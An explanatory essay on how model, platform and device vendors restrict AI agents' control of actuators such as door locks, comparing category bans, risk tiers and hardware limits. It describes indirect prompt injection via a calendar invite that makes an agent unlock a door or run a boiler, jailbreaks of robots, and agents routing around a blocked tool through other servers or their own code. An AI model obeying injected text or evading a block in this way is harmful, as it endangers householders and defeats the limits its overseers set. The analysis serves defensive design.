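# How vendors decide which physical devices an AI agent may never control

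## How an AI agent's command reaches a physical device

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. A tool is a function or program that the agent can call, such as "set temperature" or "run code". Many tools act only on files, web pages or databases. Others operate an actuator, the part of a machine that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as a motor, valve, heater, pump or lock. In a forum post launching a research group on robot safety, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson define "physical AI" as any system that has at least one actuator and acts with some autonomy. This definition arguably covers a thermostat under an agent's control as well as humanoid robots.

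The vendors of the model, the platform that connects devices, and the device itself each decide separately which actuators an agent may move, because none of them controls the whole path from a user's sentence to a moving part. For example, Google opened its home platform to outside agents in September 2026 but did not let them unlock doors, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents*. That rule takes effect at one point on the path. Tracing the command "unlock the front door" from start to finish shows what the rule can and can't block.

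### From the sentence to the bolt

The route below is typical for a lock that connects to the internet. Some routes are shorter.

| Layer | Who runs it | What information reaches it | How it could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model vendor, or the user if the model runs at home | The user's words, tool descriptions, results of earlier calls | Decline, and request no tool |
| Agent program | An app company, often the model vendor | The whole conversation and every connected tool | Ask the user first, or drop the request |
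| Tool protocol (server) | A platform, a device maker or a hobbyist | The tool's name, its inputs, the caller's permissions | Leave the tool off the list, or return an error |
| Home platform | A company such as Google, or the householder | Device types, rooms, current state, history | Keep a device or an action away from agents |
| Maker's cloud | The lock's maker | The account, the lock's identity, the command | Reject the command, or demand a code |
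| Controller | The maker writes its software; it runs inside the lock | The command, the battery level, the bolt's position | Ignore a command outside set bounds |
| Actuator | Nobody separately; it is a part of the lock | An electrical signal | Only by being unable to move |

A language model outputs only text, so to control a device it writes a short structured request that names a tool (set lock) and fills in the details (front door, unlocked). What it knows about the house is also mostly text. In *AI home automation digital assistant*, a post on the forum of Node-RED (software for wiring devices together), the builder of one such system warns that tool descriptions and error messages are all the model gets from the designer. The model can't see the porch unless another tool supplies camera footage. This is a problem because the same instruction can be safe or dangerous depending on the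 scene, as Alt and colleagues point out.

The agent program is the app where the conversation takes place. It receives the model's request and can pass it on through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format agents use to find and call tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024. The MCP team reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits when it announced the current version in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

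Under MCP, the agent program first requests a list of tools from a server, the program that offers them. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. The model picks a tool, the agent program sends the call, and the server returns a result or an error. A call can be refused at several points in this process. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the list to vary with the caller's permissions, so a server could offer "unlock" to the owner's agent but not to a lodger's. The server can also pause a call and ask the user to confirm it. Since July, messages sent over the web have carried the tool's name in the outer header, so a company's network gateway can block a call by name without reading the rest of the message. The specification requires servers to have access control but only recommends that a person always be able to deny a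 call.

In the Model Context Protocol architecture, the full conversation stays with the agent program, and each server receives only the context it needs. This is good for privacy, but it means that a server can firmly block a call to unlock the front door without receiving the reason for the call. If the call was prompted by a stranger's email that the agent had just read, only the model and the agent program have the evidence.

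The home platform then matches "the front door" to a particular device. openHAB, an open-source platform, does this with a model of the home's rooms and equipment plus fuzzy matching, so users don't have to remember exact names, but it can match the wrong door. Because the platform has the device listed as a lock, it is a natural place for rules about device types.

Such rules may cover only some routes through a platform. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes two sets of tools for agents on its open-source platform. One reaches only the devices that the householder has exposed. The other can read everything and "perform any action", but requires an administrator's account. By default an agent gets both. A householder can make the main address read-only, but each set of tools also has its own address, which ignores that setting. An agent may therefore still be able to control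 a lock that the householder has not exposed.

The command usually travels from the platform to the device maker's cloud, such as the servers a lock company uses to relay messages to its locks. Some commands can skip that cloud. Google lets Android users with a suitable hub control compatible devices locally if the devices follow Matter, a shared standard for home equipment. A command can also bypass the big home platforms. Shah (2025), a product manager at the chip maker Espressif, announced an MCP server that connects agents such as Claude to devices on the company's own RainMaker platform. A rule applies only to commands that pass through the layer where it is set, so a Google rule can't block a command that doesn't go through Google.

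The final layer consists of the controller, a small computer inside the lock, and the motor that turns the bolt. The controller typically checks that the message is genuine and that the battery has enough charge to turn the bolt. It does not receive the user's words. Unless an earlier layer has labeled the command's source, the controller cannot distinguish an agent's "unlock" command from one sent by the owner's phone.

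The controller needs a plan for bringing the machine to its safe state, or keeping it there, when control fails. Engineers use "safe state" to mean the condition in which a machine does no harm. A heater's safe state is off, but a lock's depends on the danger. A locked door keeps burglars out but may trap people in a fire, so makers of electric locks sell some models that unlock when the power fails and others that stay locked. A safe state is even harder to define for robots. Alt and colleagues call it an open problem to define safe behaviour for a robot in a kitchen with a child in it, since nobody can list every situation in advance.

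### Four ways to refuse

A refusal can take four forms: contract terms, model training, software that hides or blocks a tool, and hardware that cannot comply. Contract terms are missing from the table because they act on people, not commands. The four forms differ considerably in what they fail to stop. A mistaken agent has misunderstood something and sends a correctly formed but wrong command. A determined agent looks for another route when one is blocked, either because it is pursuing its task too hard or because an attacker is steering it.

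Contract terms, such as Anthropic's Usage Policy, bind people and companies. A vendor can enforce them by closing an account or suing, which is a serious threat to a business that has built a product on the vendor's model. But contract terms don't block a command on its way to a lock, whether it comes from an agent that has made a mistake or from one that a burglar is using.

Vendors can train a model to decline certain requests. Of all the forms of refusal, this one can take the fullest account of what a request means. For example, a model may help with "I'm locked out of my house" and decline "I'm locked out of my ex-wife's house". But training makes refusal likely without guaranteeing it. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) cites research showing that robots built on language models inherit their vulnerability to jailbreaking, the use of crafted prompts to get past trained refusals.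 It warns that attackers could use jailbreaking to make a robot set off explosives or run into people. Training also does little when an agent misreads a situation, because the agent doesn't recognize that there is anything to refuse.

Software can keep an agent from using a tool by hiding it or by blocking it. If the server leaves "unlock" off the list, the model doesn't know the tool exists. The Node-RED builder's server lists only tools that match installed devices, though it does this to reduce the model's mistakes rather than to prohibit anything. A blocked tool stays on the list, but calling it returns an error. MCP's designers recommend passing such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This works for a mistyped date, but when the action is prohibited, the error may prompt the agent to try something else. Hiding and blocking both reliably stop a mistaken agent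 as long as it sticks to that route. An agent that looks for another route may find a second server, or a general tool that can run any command.

MCP lets a server label its tools as read-only or destructive. Agent programs use these labels mainly to decide when to ask for approval, which is a person's consent to one action before the agent carries it out. The labels are weaker than a block, though easy to mistake for one. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team wrote that they are hints and enforce nothing, since a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. The terms also come from software, so they can miss physical risks. Unlocking a door destroys nothing and a second call reverses it, so an honest programmer might well label the tool non-destructive, even though a burglary that follows can't be undone.

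Some hardware is physically unable to carry out an agent's command. Software cannot turn a deadbolt that has no motor, for example. Other equipment has an independent limit, a bound on speed, force, heat, dose or the like that it enforces whatever the model outputs. A water heater with a thermal cut-out stops at the same temperature for a confused agent, a hijacked one and a careless human. Such a limit works only if the equipment can measure the harm. It would not keep a burglar from using a motorized front-door lock, because the motor makes the same small turn for a burglar as for the owner. Alt and colleagues also worry that a robot with physical access to its own body might remove the guardrails on it. An agent that can only send messages to a lock cannot do this, provided that no message can change the limit.

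### Accidents and misuse

Google's *Focus on Agents*, part of the company's security guidance, separates accidental "rogue actions" from malicious ones. This is much the same as the distinction between an accident, in which the machine does something nobody wanted, and misuse, in which it does what the wrong person wanted. In the accidental example, an agent emails the wrong Mike. In the malicious one, an attacker sends a calendar invitation with a hidden rule to open the front door when the user says an unrelated keyword. When the agent reads the calendar for an ordinary task, the rule enters the same stream of text as the user's own requests. The user later says the keyword, and the door opens. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It would look like a malfunction to the householder, but it is misuse because the attacker wanted the door open.

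Accidents and misuse also have different causes. Perlo and colleagues trace accidents to badly specified goals, failing hardware, models that don't account for what the robot is handling, and differences between simulated training and the real world. In their example, a robot sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Better models and testing should reduce such accidents. Misuse involves an opponent who adapts and doesn't need to touch a computer. Alt and colleagues describe trials in which text on posters and bags was enough to redirect real robots.

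### Three positions, five questions

Vendors and their critics have three broad answers to what an agent may control:

- **Ban whole categories.** Vendors should adopt category bans, rules that forbid an agent a whole type of device or action, whatever the circumstances.
- **Grade permissions by risk.** Vendors should sort actions into risk tiers, levels assigned by likely harm that fix which safeguards each action needs, from none at all to approval every time.
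- **Build limits into the equipment.** Makers should put independent limits in the device, so that safety doesn't rest on what the model outputs.

These positions differ in how they handle accidents and misuse. A ban on unlocking, if it holds, stops both the wrong-door mistake and the calendar attack, but it also keeps an owner whose hands are full of shopping from having the agent unlock the door. Approval gives the owner a chance to catch either one, but it is worthless if the wrong person taps "yes". An independent limit applies no matter who gave the order, so it is effective where too much force or heat does the damage but nearly useless for a lock.

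The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. **Does the danger lie in the device or in its use?** A category ban makes sense only if the type of device predicts the harm fairly well. If the purpose and the setting matter more, tiers have the advantage.
2. **How reliable must an agent be?** Someone who thinks that an agent can earn trust through testing will want permissions that loosen over time. Someone who doubts that any test could show enough will want a ban, or a separate protective part that works when the agent fails.
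3. **Can people supervise what they approve?** Risk tiers lean heavily on approval, and often on supervision too, which means a person watching the equipment run with the power to stop it. Both assume that the person is paying attention.
4. **Does a ban hold when the agent has other tools?** A rule against one tool may mean little to an agent that can reach the same actuator through another platform, or write its own code.
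5. **Do bans survive customers who want exceptions?** A ban with no exceptions costs its vendor sales, and some of the customers asking for exceptions are governments.

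## The case for banning whole categories of device

A person can think that AI agents are useful, and that nearly all of their commands are correct, and still want vendors to keep them away from door locks altogether. The argument for a category ban rests on four premises:

1. Some physical harms are permanent.
2. The vendor can't see the place where the agent will act.
3. The model and the user both make mistakes, and an attacker can manipulate either of them.
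4. A ban is easy to state, enforce and audit.

If all of these claims are true, a vendor that lets agents unlock doors is relying on judgment it can't check, in cases where it can't repair the damage, even though a ban would be easy and dependable. This is a good argument, but its weakest part is the claim that bans are easy, which is true of some bans and badly wrong about others, including some of the broadest.

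### What Google blocks

Home MCP, the server through which Google lets outside agents run a Google Home, went into early access on September 16, 2026. Any agent that can call MCP tools may connect. *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home* (Li, 2026) lists Google's own Antigravity alongside Claude, Hermes and OpenClaw. Few households can use it yet. Constantin reports that Google has opened it only to US subscribers on a $20-a-month plan, who must first set up a Google Cloud project. Once connected, an agent has access to every device in the home and to the record of past events, so a parent can ask what the children did after school and get the video clips.

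Google blocks far fewer commands than it allows. According to Ben's German report on the launch, *Claude darf jetzt das Licht schalten* (2026), Google expressly blocks security-critical commands such as unlocking a door. It also limits how many commands an agent can send in a given time. Unlocking a door is the only example Ben gives, so the exact scope of the ban is unclear, but it probably also covers opening a garage door or turning off an alarm.

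Google is a little more specific about Gemini, its own assistant. On the help page for the Gemini mobile app, Google says Gemini can't help with "some actions on security devices, like unlocking a door", and can't complete security actions that require a PIN. Gemini can run lights, thermostats, heaters, blinds, washers and coffee makers. In an earlier notice about the same feature, Google gave a longer list of security devices: gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. In both texts, Google rules out only some actions on these devices.

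Vendors seem to treat locking differently from unlocking, though the wording is unclear. The help page gives unlocking as its example and doesn't mention locking. Constantin's article is inconsistent, since its summary for search engines puts door locks off limits but its introduction says only that unlocking stays blocked. A distinction would make sense because an agent that unlocks a door by mistake may let in a burglar, while locking one by mistake is usually a nuisance.

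In Google's format for device makers, locking and unlocking are a single command. Google's *Smart Home Garage Guide* shows it as LockUnlock, with a setting that is true for locking. A filter that reads only the command's name has to block both actions or neither. To block only unlocking, it must also read the setting, which is trivial to program if someone knows to do it.

In 2021, Google required "secondary user verification" when its older voice assistant was used to unlock doors, Chrome Unboxed reported. Google banned control of locks when language models replaced that assistant. One plausible reason is that a PIN typed or spoken to a language model becomes part of the text the model works from, where an attacker who hijacks the agent could find and use it.

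### Permanent harm

A vendor can refund a mistaken purchase or restore a deleted file, but it can't undo an assault by someone its product let into a house. Permanent harm also limits how a vendor can learn from mistakes. A company can release a shopping agent, watch it order the wrong shoes, and fix it. If it improved an agent that controls locks in the same way, some customers would be burgled in the process.

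The permanence of the harm doesn't explain where Google drew its line. Google blocks Gemini from unlocking doors but lets it turn on heaters, even though a heater too close to a curtain can burn a house down, and a fire is at least as permanent as a theft. Google addresses that risk only with a warning on its help page that home controls are "for convenience only" and that users shouldn't rely on Gemini where a failure to start or stop could injure someone.

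Locks probably differ from other devices because they keep out people who want to get in, so a stranger can gain when one fails. Few strangers gain anything by warming someone else's living room. The premise should therefore be narrowed to say that permanent harm is a reason for a ban mainly where somebody is trying to cause it, or where the agent makes mistakes often enough to matter even without an attacker.

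Refusing to act can also do permanent harm. If a resident has collapsed in the hall, leaving the door locked is more dangerous than unlocking it.

### What the vendor can't see

Google knows a good deal about the home, but usually not who is on the porch or what the user told the agent. It may not know which model sent a request either, because each user connects through a personal cloud project and the credentials identify that project. A carefully tested agent could therefore look much the same to Google as a weekend experiment.

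Google's limited view of outside agents can't be the whole reason for the ban. Google also stops Gemini from unlocking doors, even though Google knows the model, wrote the app and has access to the conversation.

Google Home lets parents add children under 13 as members of the household, and those children can unlock the front door when they get home from school, according to CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update*. Google can't see that porch any better than the others, and children can be easy to manipulate, so it is unclear why Google trusts a ten-year-old with a command that it denies to a frontier model.

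A defender of the ban can reasonably reply that the child is usually at the door and that the parents know the child. The best reply is that a hidden instruction which fools one copy of a model will probably fool thousands of identical copies, whereas someone who tricks one child into opening a door has to start again with the next. This argument is better than the one about what vendors can see, because it would still hold if Google had a camera on every porch, as long as a model made the decision.

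### Mistakes and manipulation

Nobody in this debate seriously claims that agents are immune to error or attack. Google's own documentation for Home MCP, which Constantin quotes, warns that connecting an agent can lead to "unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

Nassi, Cohen and Yair, in *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), made a calendar attack like the one in Google's security guidance work on Gemini in a real apartment fitted with smart devices. Gemini turned off lights, opened the shutters and switched on the boiler without the resident asking for any of it. Google added defenses after the researchers reported the problem. Those defenses may well stop that exact attack, and newer models resist many such tricks better than the models of 2025 did. But an attacker can try many phrasings and needs only one to work.

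The experiment supports some kind of ban, but it is less clear that it supports Google's. Gemini opened the shutters and switched on the boiler, and a rule against unlocking doors would have prevented neither. If an attacker's ability to manipulate the model were enough to justify a ban, nearly everything in the house would have to be banned, and the product would be pointless. The argument therefore also needs the premise about permanent harm. The strongest candidates for a ban are actions that attackers want, that agents can be tricked into, and that cause harm nobody can repair. Unlocking a front door meets all three conditions, while switching on a boiler meets them only if the attacker is unusually spiteful.

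### Easy to state, enforce and audit

Google's rule is simple enough to write in code, and Google can enforce it on its own server, which every Home MCP command must pass through. The rule is also simple to audit, because an inspector can search the logs for unlock commands that succeeded through Home MCP and should find none. If Google instead allowed unlocking "when appropriate", the inspector would have to reconstruct what was happening at each door.

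Other category bans are far harder to enforce. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a family of models it released in 2025, bans a list of activities that carry a risk of death or bodily harm. The list includes weapons and the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". This covers much more than a door lock and, as written, is about as firm as a ban can be.

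The policy's scope is unclear, however, because it forbids uses "related to" these activities. A Llama model that moves a crane is clearly covered. One that drafts the crane's maintenance schedule might be, and a cautious lawyer could worry about one that translates the crane's manual. Enforcement is a bigger problem. Meta lets people download Llama and run it on their own computers, so the model's commands to the crane don't pass through Meta, and the company can't block them or inspect a log of them. It would have to hear about the crane from someone else and then take legal action.

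A builder who takes the policy seriously can also choose another model. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 license, which doesn't restrict what people use them for. Meta's ban therefore mostly affects companies that have lawyers and want to keep Meta's goodwill. Those include many makers of heavy machinery, so the ban has some value, but it can't block a request the way a server can.

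Software companies wrote bans like this long before language models. In the 1990s, licenses for Java, Sun Microsystems' programming language, warned that it was not meant for controlling nuclear facilities, aircraft or life-support machines. Sun later used two versions of the nuclear sentence in its open-source licenses. In one, the user acknowledges that the software is not "designed, licensed or intended" for use in a nuclear facility. The other leaves out "licensed", so it declines to vouch for that use but does not forbid it, as the first does.

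Sun had no special knowledge of reactors. It was giving away general-purpose software, it couldn't inspect the plants where people might install it, and a single accident could have cost more than the company was worth. Those reasons were enough for Sun to exclude reactors from its license. But the exclusion protected people living near a reactor only if the operator read it and chose other software. The same wish to limit liability is easy to see in AI licenses, so the breadth of a contractual ban is a poor guide to how much safety it provides.

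In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical processes in places such as power stations, waterworks and factories. The agencies advise operators that AI such as large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems.

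This advice is nonbinding, and it rules out a role rather than a type of equipment. An operator who follows it could let a language model summarize a turbine's maintenance records but not decide whether the turbine is safe to run. This seems a better place to draw the line than Meta's, because the risk comes from what the model decides, and most of the useful work around a turbine involves no safety decision. But a role is harder to audit than a device. If a tired engineer keeps the turbine running based on a summary the model wrote, it isn't obvious who made the safety decision.

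A ban is easy to enforce when it covers a narrow, named action and the vendor applies it at a point that every command must pass through. Enforcement gets harder as the category gets wider or vaguer, and it is rarely easy once the vendor has handed over the software. Some devices are also hard to categorize. A smart plug, for example, can switch a lamp or a heater, depending on what someone plugs into it.

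### When a fixed rule is cheaper

Legal scholars have long argued about a similar choice, and Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) is the classic economic treatment of it. A rule settles in advance what people may do, such as by banning driving above 55 miles per hour, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves that to whoever judges the case later. Kaplow compares the costs of writing each kind of law, finding out what it requires, and applying it.

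Rules take more work to write than standards, because the author must work out the answer beforehand, but they are easier to apply. With a speed limit, for example, the driver can read the sign and the police officer can read the radar gun. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the situation comes up. If it arises millions of times in much the same form, a rule saves far more work than it takes to write. If it arises rarely and looks different each time, a standard takes less work overall, because nobody has to work out every answer in advance.

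Requests to unlock a door are frequent and fairly similar, so Kaplow's analysis supports using a rule, though not necessarily a simple one. Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how complicated the law is. The common complaint that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones applies to simple rules. "Agents may never unlock doors" and "agents may unlock the door between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m. if the owner's phone is within ten meters" are both rules. Both settle the matter in advance, and a computer can apply either one with very little computation. Someone who cites Kaplow to support a flat ban therefore needs a further argument that the simple rule is better than the complicated one.

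AI also lowers the cost of judging cases one by one. In 1992, that meant paying lawyers and judges, but a language model can weigh the circumstances of a single request for a fraction of a cent. A rule therefore loses much of its usual saving, and the argument depends on how well the model judges. If it can judge well, a standard looks better than it did in 1992, but the low cost is little help if a stranger can talk the model into the wrong answer.

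Users benefit from a clear rule only if they know what it is. A developer who has read only that Google blocks "security-critical commands" can't tell exactly which commands are blocked, just as a driver told to avoid excessive speed doesn't know the limit. The code on Google's server must contain a definite list of blocked actions, so publishing the full list would take Google almost no effort.

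### A break-even sum

The case for a ban depends heavily on the error rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a wrongful unlocking costs $20,000 on average, counting theft, repairs and distress, and that each correct unlocking saves the resident trouble worth $0.50. The expected loss per unlocking is the error rate multiplied by $20,000. That loss exceeds $0.50, making a ban worthwhile, when the error rate is above about one in 40,000.

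| Wrongful unlockings | Expected loss per unlocking | Net effect of allowing one | Net effect over a year, at four a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.20 | Gain of $0.30 | Gain of $438 |
| 1 in 40,000 | $0.50 | None | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2.00 | Loss of $1.50 | Loss of $2,190 |

The ban does a household more harm than good if the agent makes one error in 100,000, but it is clearly worth having at one in 10,000. Attackers could easily raise the error rate from the first figure to the second. Without attackers, the rate depends on the model, and a vendor can measure it by testing. With attackers, it also depends on how hard they try, and they will try harder once a few million doors respond to agents. Tests before launch measure the rate when nobody has yet had much reason to attack the agent.

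Uncertainty also strengthens the case for a ban. Suppose a vendor is 90 percent sure that the true rate is one in 100,000, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is one in 5,000. The expected loss is then $0.58 per unlocking, which favors the ban even though the agent is probably safe enough. The higher rate is 20 times worse, so even a small chance of it can change the decision. Someone who favors loosening permissions over time would answer that the vendor should find out the true rate, and that a ban prevents this. A limited trial could produce the evidence, at some risk to the people in it.

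The sum counts everyone's gains and losses, but a vendor mainly weighs its own. Suppose agents unlock the door four times a day in each of a million homes, with one error per 100,000 unlockings. Residents gain a net $1.2 million a day, very little of which goes to the vendor, while the vendor is blamed for 40 wrongful unlockings a day. It would be rational for the vendor to ban unlocking even though its customers would be better off without the ban. Vendors' own bans are therefore weak evidence that the banned actions do more harm than good.

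The comparison also leaves out any protection short of a ban. If asking the owner first stopped nine out of ten wrongful unlockings, the loss at one error in 10,000 would fall from $2.00 to $0.20. The ban would then be better only if being asked reduced the $0.50 benefit by more than $0.30.

### A carer at the door

The obvious objection to a ban is that it also applies in emergencies. A carer might see through the window that a resident has fallen and ask an agent to open the door, which the agent can't do. The average benefit of letting an agent unlock a door may be only $0.50, but in a case like this it is thousands of dollars or a life.

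Emergencies can be included in the calculation. If one request in 10,000 is an emergency in which the agent's help is worth $5,000, the average benefit doubles to $1.00, and the break-even point moves to one error in 20,000. At one error in 10,000, the ban is still the better choice. But if help in the emergency is worth $20,000, the average benefit is $2.50, and allowing control is better at that same error rate. The answer depends on rare events whose frequency nobody knows, so confident figures for real products deserve some suspicion.

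A ban does less harm if people can still control the device another way. When someone asks Gemini for an action it doesn't support, the Gemini app opens the Google Home app or offers a link to it, and the user can control the device there. The carer could phone the resident's daughter, who could unlock the door from her own phone in seconds. With this fallback, an emergency counts against the ban only if nobody with the app answers. For most people on most days, the ban only adds a few taps.

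Letting an agent unlock the door helps some people more than others. A person who can't easily use their hands may depend on voice control to answer the door at all. For that person each unlocking is worth much more than $0.50, several times a day, and opening the app is not a workable fallback. This is a stronger objection to a ban than the emergency, because the need is real and arises often for the people it affects. A flat ban takes voice unlocking away from them to prevent a risk that falls mostly on other households. The obvious remedy is an exception, with extra checks, for users who need one, but the rule would then no longer be a category ban.

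Defenders of the ban have a good reply about emergencies. A burglar could also tell an agent, "I'm the carer, she's fallen, please open the door." An exception for emergencies would require someone to judge quickly, on a stranger's word, whether an emergency is real, and the ban was meant to avoid that judgment.

### Unofficial connections

The other common objection is that people will get around a ban by connecting their agents some other way, and end up less safe than if the vendor had allowed the action and supervised it.

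People do build their own connections. Months before Home MCP, programmers had published at least two unofficial servers for controlling Google's Nest devices: *Google Home / Nest MCP Server* in April 2026 and *go-google-home-mcp* (2026) in July. Both send their commands through Google's own interface for Nest hardware, so Google still decides what they can reach, and neither shows a ban failing. The interface covers thermostats, cameras, doorbells and a smart display, but not locks. *Google Home / Nest MCP Server* adds its own precaution by keeping device commands switched off until the user enables them.

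The more serious route avoids Google. A householder can connect a lock to Home Assistant, whose default settings may let an agent unlock it. Hermes, which Google names as a client for Home MCP, also works with Home Assistant. Nous Research's *Home Assistant Integration* describes an official plugin that gives Hermes tools for querying and controlling devices. So a Hermes user blocked by Google could connect the lock to Home Assistant and ask again.

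Whether this defeats the ban depends on how many people do it. In the case where agents make one error in 10,000, allowing them to unlock doors loses $1.50 per request. If unofficial connections are four times as error-prone, the net loss is $7.50 for each request that moves to them, and the ban still does more good than harm unless over a fifth of all requests move. A fifth seems high, because setting up Home Assistant takes an evening and most people who want a door open will use the app or a key. It would be less surprising among people who can't use either, since they have the most to gain from switching. Home MCP has been in early access for less than three months, and only for a small group of subscribers, so it's too early to know the real share.

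## The case for permissions graded by risk

A laboratory robot that moves liquid between tubes makes the same movements whether the tubes hold salt water or a live virus. Banning agents from such robots blocks many harmless runs to prevent a few dangerous ones, while allowing them on every run includes those that handle the virus. People who favor risk tiers want safeguards to match the likely harm, with none for salt water and several for the virus.

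The case for grading permissions by risk is much stronger for general-purpose machines than for front doors, where most requests are alike and would cause similar harm if they went wrong. A robot arm can stack foam blocks or swing a steel casting over somebody's head, and a pump can water tomatoes or deliver a drug. The more varied a device's uses, the harder it is to predict the harm from its name, and the more useful work a ban prevents.

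Grading also encourages precautions. A factory that wants an agent to run a press can earn permission by fitting a guard and training a supervisor, whereas under a ban it would be refused even with both in place.

### Anthropic's rules for machines

Anthropic has probably written the most detailed graded rules for hardware of any large model vendor. These rules are new and appear in the version of its *Usage Policy* that took effect on November 12, 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) listed high-risk uses such as legal guidance, insurance and hiring, but had no section on physical actions. The 2025 version still had seven broad categories. In *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, Rijo (2026) counts 11 areas of advice and six kinds of physical action in the text that replaced it. Anthropic explains in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that Claude has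 taken on longer and more independent work over the past year.

Anthropic tells users who connect Claude to hardware that they should assess three things:

1. What could happen if something goes wrong.
2. How badly, and how widely, that could affect people.
3. How much control the user keeps relative to the model's autonomy, including the risk that somebody manipulates the model.

These are sensible questions, but the answers don't decide which rules apply, and Anthropic doesn't ask to see them. The stricter rules depend on whether hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval, and whether that hardware, or equipment linked to it, can do any of the following.

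| High-risk physical action | Examples |
|---|---|
| Move through shared space | Steering a car, drone or mobile robot where people may be present |
| Apply force that could injure | Moving arms, presses, hoists, doors, gates or conveyors |
| Control hazardous energy or materials | Running heating elements, high voltage or strong lasers; dispensing dangerous chemicals or germs |
| Act on the human body | Adjusting a drug or radiation dose; moving instruments inside a patient |
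| Control safety systems | Disarming alarms, overriding emergency shutoffs, working locks that could confine someone |
| Run industrial processes | Controlling plant where a fault could hurt workers or the public, for example through contaminated food |

The test depends on what the equipment can do, regardless of what the agent has asked it to do. A robot arm strong enough to break a wrist meets the test even when it is folding towels. Anthropic therefore grades equipment by capability first, then accounts for circumstances through exclusions.

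For everything in the table, the user must arrange for a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or it loses its connection to Anthropic. Any limits on speed, force, dose and the like must come from the equipment or a controller independent of the model. All six kinds of equipment get the same controls, so a garage door and a surgical robot share a tier. Some uses, such as weapons, are prohibited outright, so the scheme has roughly three levels: free, supervised and forbidden. Three levels are coarse for a system whose main appeal is that it matches safeguards to potential harm.

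Anthropic excludes four situations from the controls:

- household devices working within the maker's safety limits, where the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience;
- plans, code or commands that a qualified person reviews before a machine executes them;
- monitoring equipment without controlling it;
- laboratory automation that handles non-hazardous materials inside enclosed instruments.

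If "worst possible outcome" is taken literally, the household exclusion would cover almost nothing, because even an agent that switches off a light while somebody is on the stairs can cause a broken hip. Anthropic presumably means the worst outcome that is at all likely, but it doesn't say so.

The tier covers only hardware that acts without human approval, so if a person approves every action, the machine falls outside the tier and no longer needs independent limits. The exclusion for reviewed commands requires a qualified reviewer, but the main test mentions only a human. Read literally, the text could allow someone tapping "yes" on a phone to take the place of a limit on force.

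Anthropic says its rules "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". A crane company may use Claude to lift loads if it provides a supervisor, a safe stop and operating limits, whereas Meta's Llama policy prohibits this use.

### Four machines under the policy

To classify a machine, a user has to check whether a person approves each action, whether the equipment can do anything listed in the table, and whether an exclusion applies.

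The first example is the laboratory robot, assumed here to work overnight in a closed case with nobody approving its steps. The case keeps the arm from hitting anyone. If the tubes hold salt water, nothing in the table applies, and the exclusion for enclosed instruments would cover the robot anyway. If they hold a virus that could make someone ill, the robot is dispensing hazardous material, so the exclusion no longer applies and the laboratory must supply the controls. If the laboratory wants to make the virus more lethal, Anthropic forbids the work altogether. The same robot could pass through all three levels in a week without any change to its hardware. This strongly supports grading permissions by risk, although the grade is reliable only if the tubes are labelled correctly.

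A garage door is harder to classify. A human has arguably approved the action if the owner says "open the garage" and Claude passes the command on, but not if Claude opens the door because the owner's phone is two streets away. The table explicitly lists doors that can strike or crush a person. Modern openers reverse when they meet an obstacle, but the household exclusion still doesn't apply, because a heavy door with a faulty sensor can injure someone. The door therefore belongs in the supervised tier, and an owner who has Claude open it from the office needs a camera and a way to stop the door.

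An ordinary front-door lock probably falls outside the tier. Its bolt moves with too little force to hurt anyone, and Anthropic mentions locks only where they could confine a person, which a lock that opens by hand from inside can't easily do. Google banned unlocking because it could let a stranger in, and none of Anthropic's six kinds describes that harm. A tier protects only against the harms its author thought of, and Anthropic was evidently thinking about injury. Helping a burglar would still break Anthropic's general rules against crime, but an honest owner whose agent unlocks the door by mistake has apparently skipped no required safeguard.

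A sidewalk delivery robot is the easiest case. It moves among pedestrians without anyone approving each movement, and no exclusion applies to it. The operator must have someone who can watch and stop it, and the robot must enforce its own speed limit. Losing the connection halfway across a road is harder to handle. Stopping there could be the most dangerous choice, so the operator should rely on the other half of Anthropic's wording, "hold a safe state", and program the robot to finish crossing before it stops.

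Two parts of the policy conflict when Claude controls an insulin pump. Suppose Claude reads a patient's glucose sensor and adjusts the dose every few minutes. The table includes worn devices that adjust a drug, so the physical controls apply. But adjusting a dose is also on Anthropic's separate list of high-risk recommendations, which a qualified person must review before anyone uses them to implement a decision. If both rules apply, someone must review every dose, even overnight. The pump would then no longer act without human approval, so the rule on physical actions would no longer apply to it.

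On one reading, a doctor could set the formula and Claude could run it under the physical controls alone, because Anthropic exempts a model from the rules on recommendations when it carries out a decision that a person has already made or applies a fixed formula without using judgment. It is unclear, though, why anyone would then want a language model to do the arithmetic. The pump's safe state after a lost connection should be a preset background rate, because pumps deliver fast-acting insulin and a patient whose pump stops can be in serious danger within hours. Medical device law also applies, as Anthropic points out.

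### Waterworks and power plants

Anthropic's policy is least clear about critical infrastructure. It allows Claude to run industrial processes in which a fault could hurt the public, under the usual controls, and a water utility's pumps are one such process. But just below the table, Anthropic reminds users that its general standards "prohibit actions related to weapons, critical infrastructure, violence, and surveillance", and running a waterworks is plainly related to critical infrastructure.

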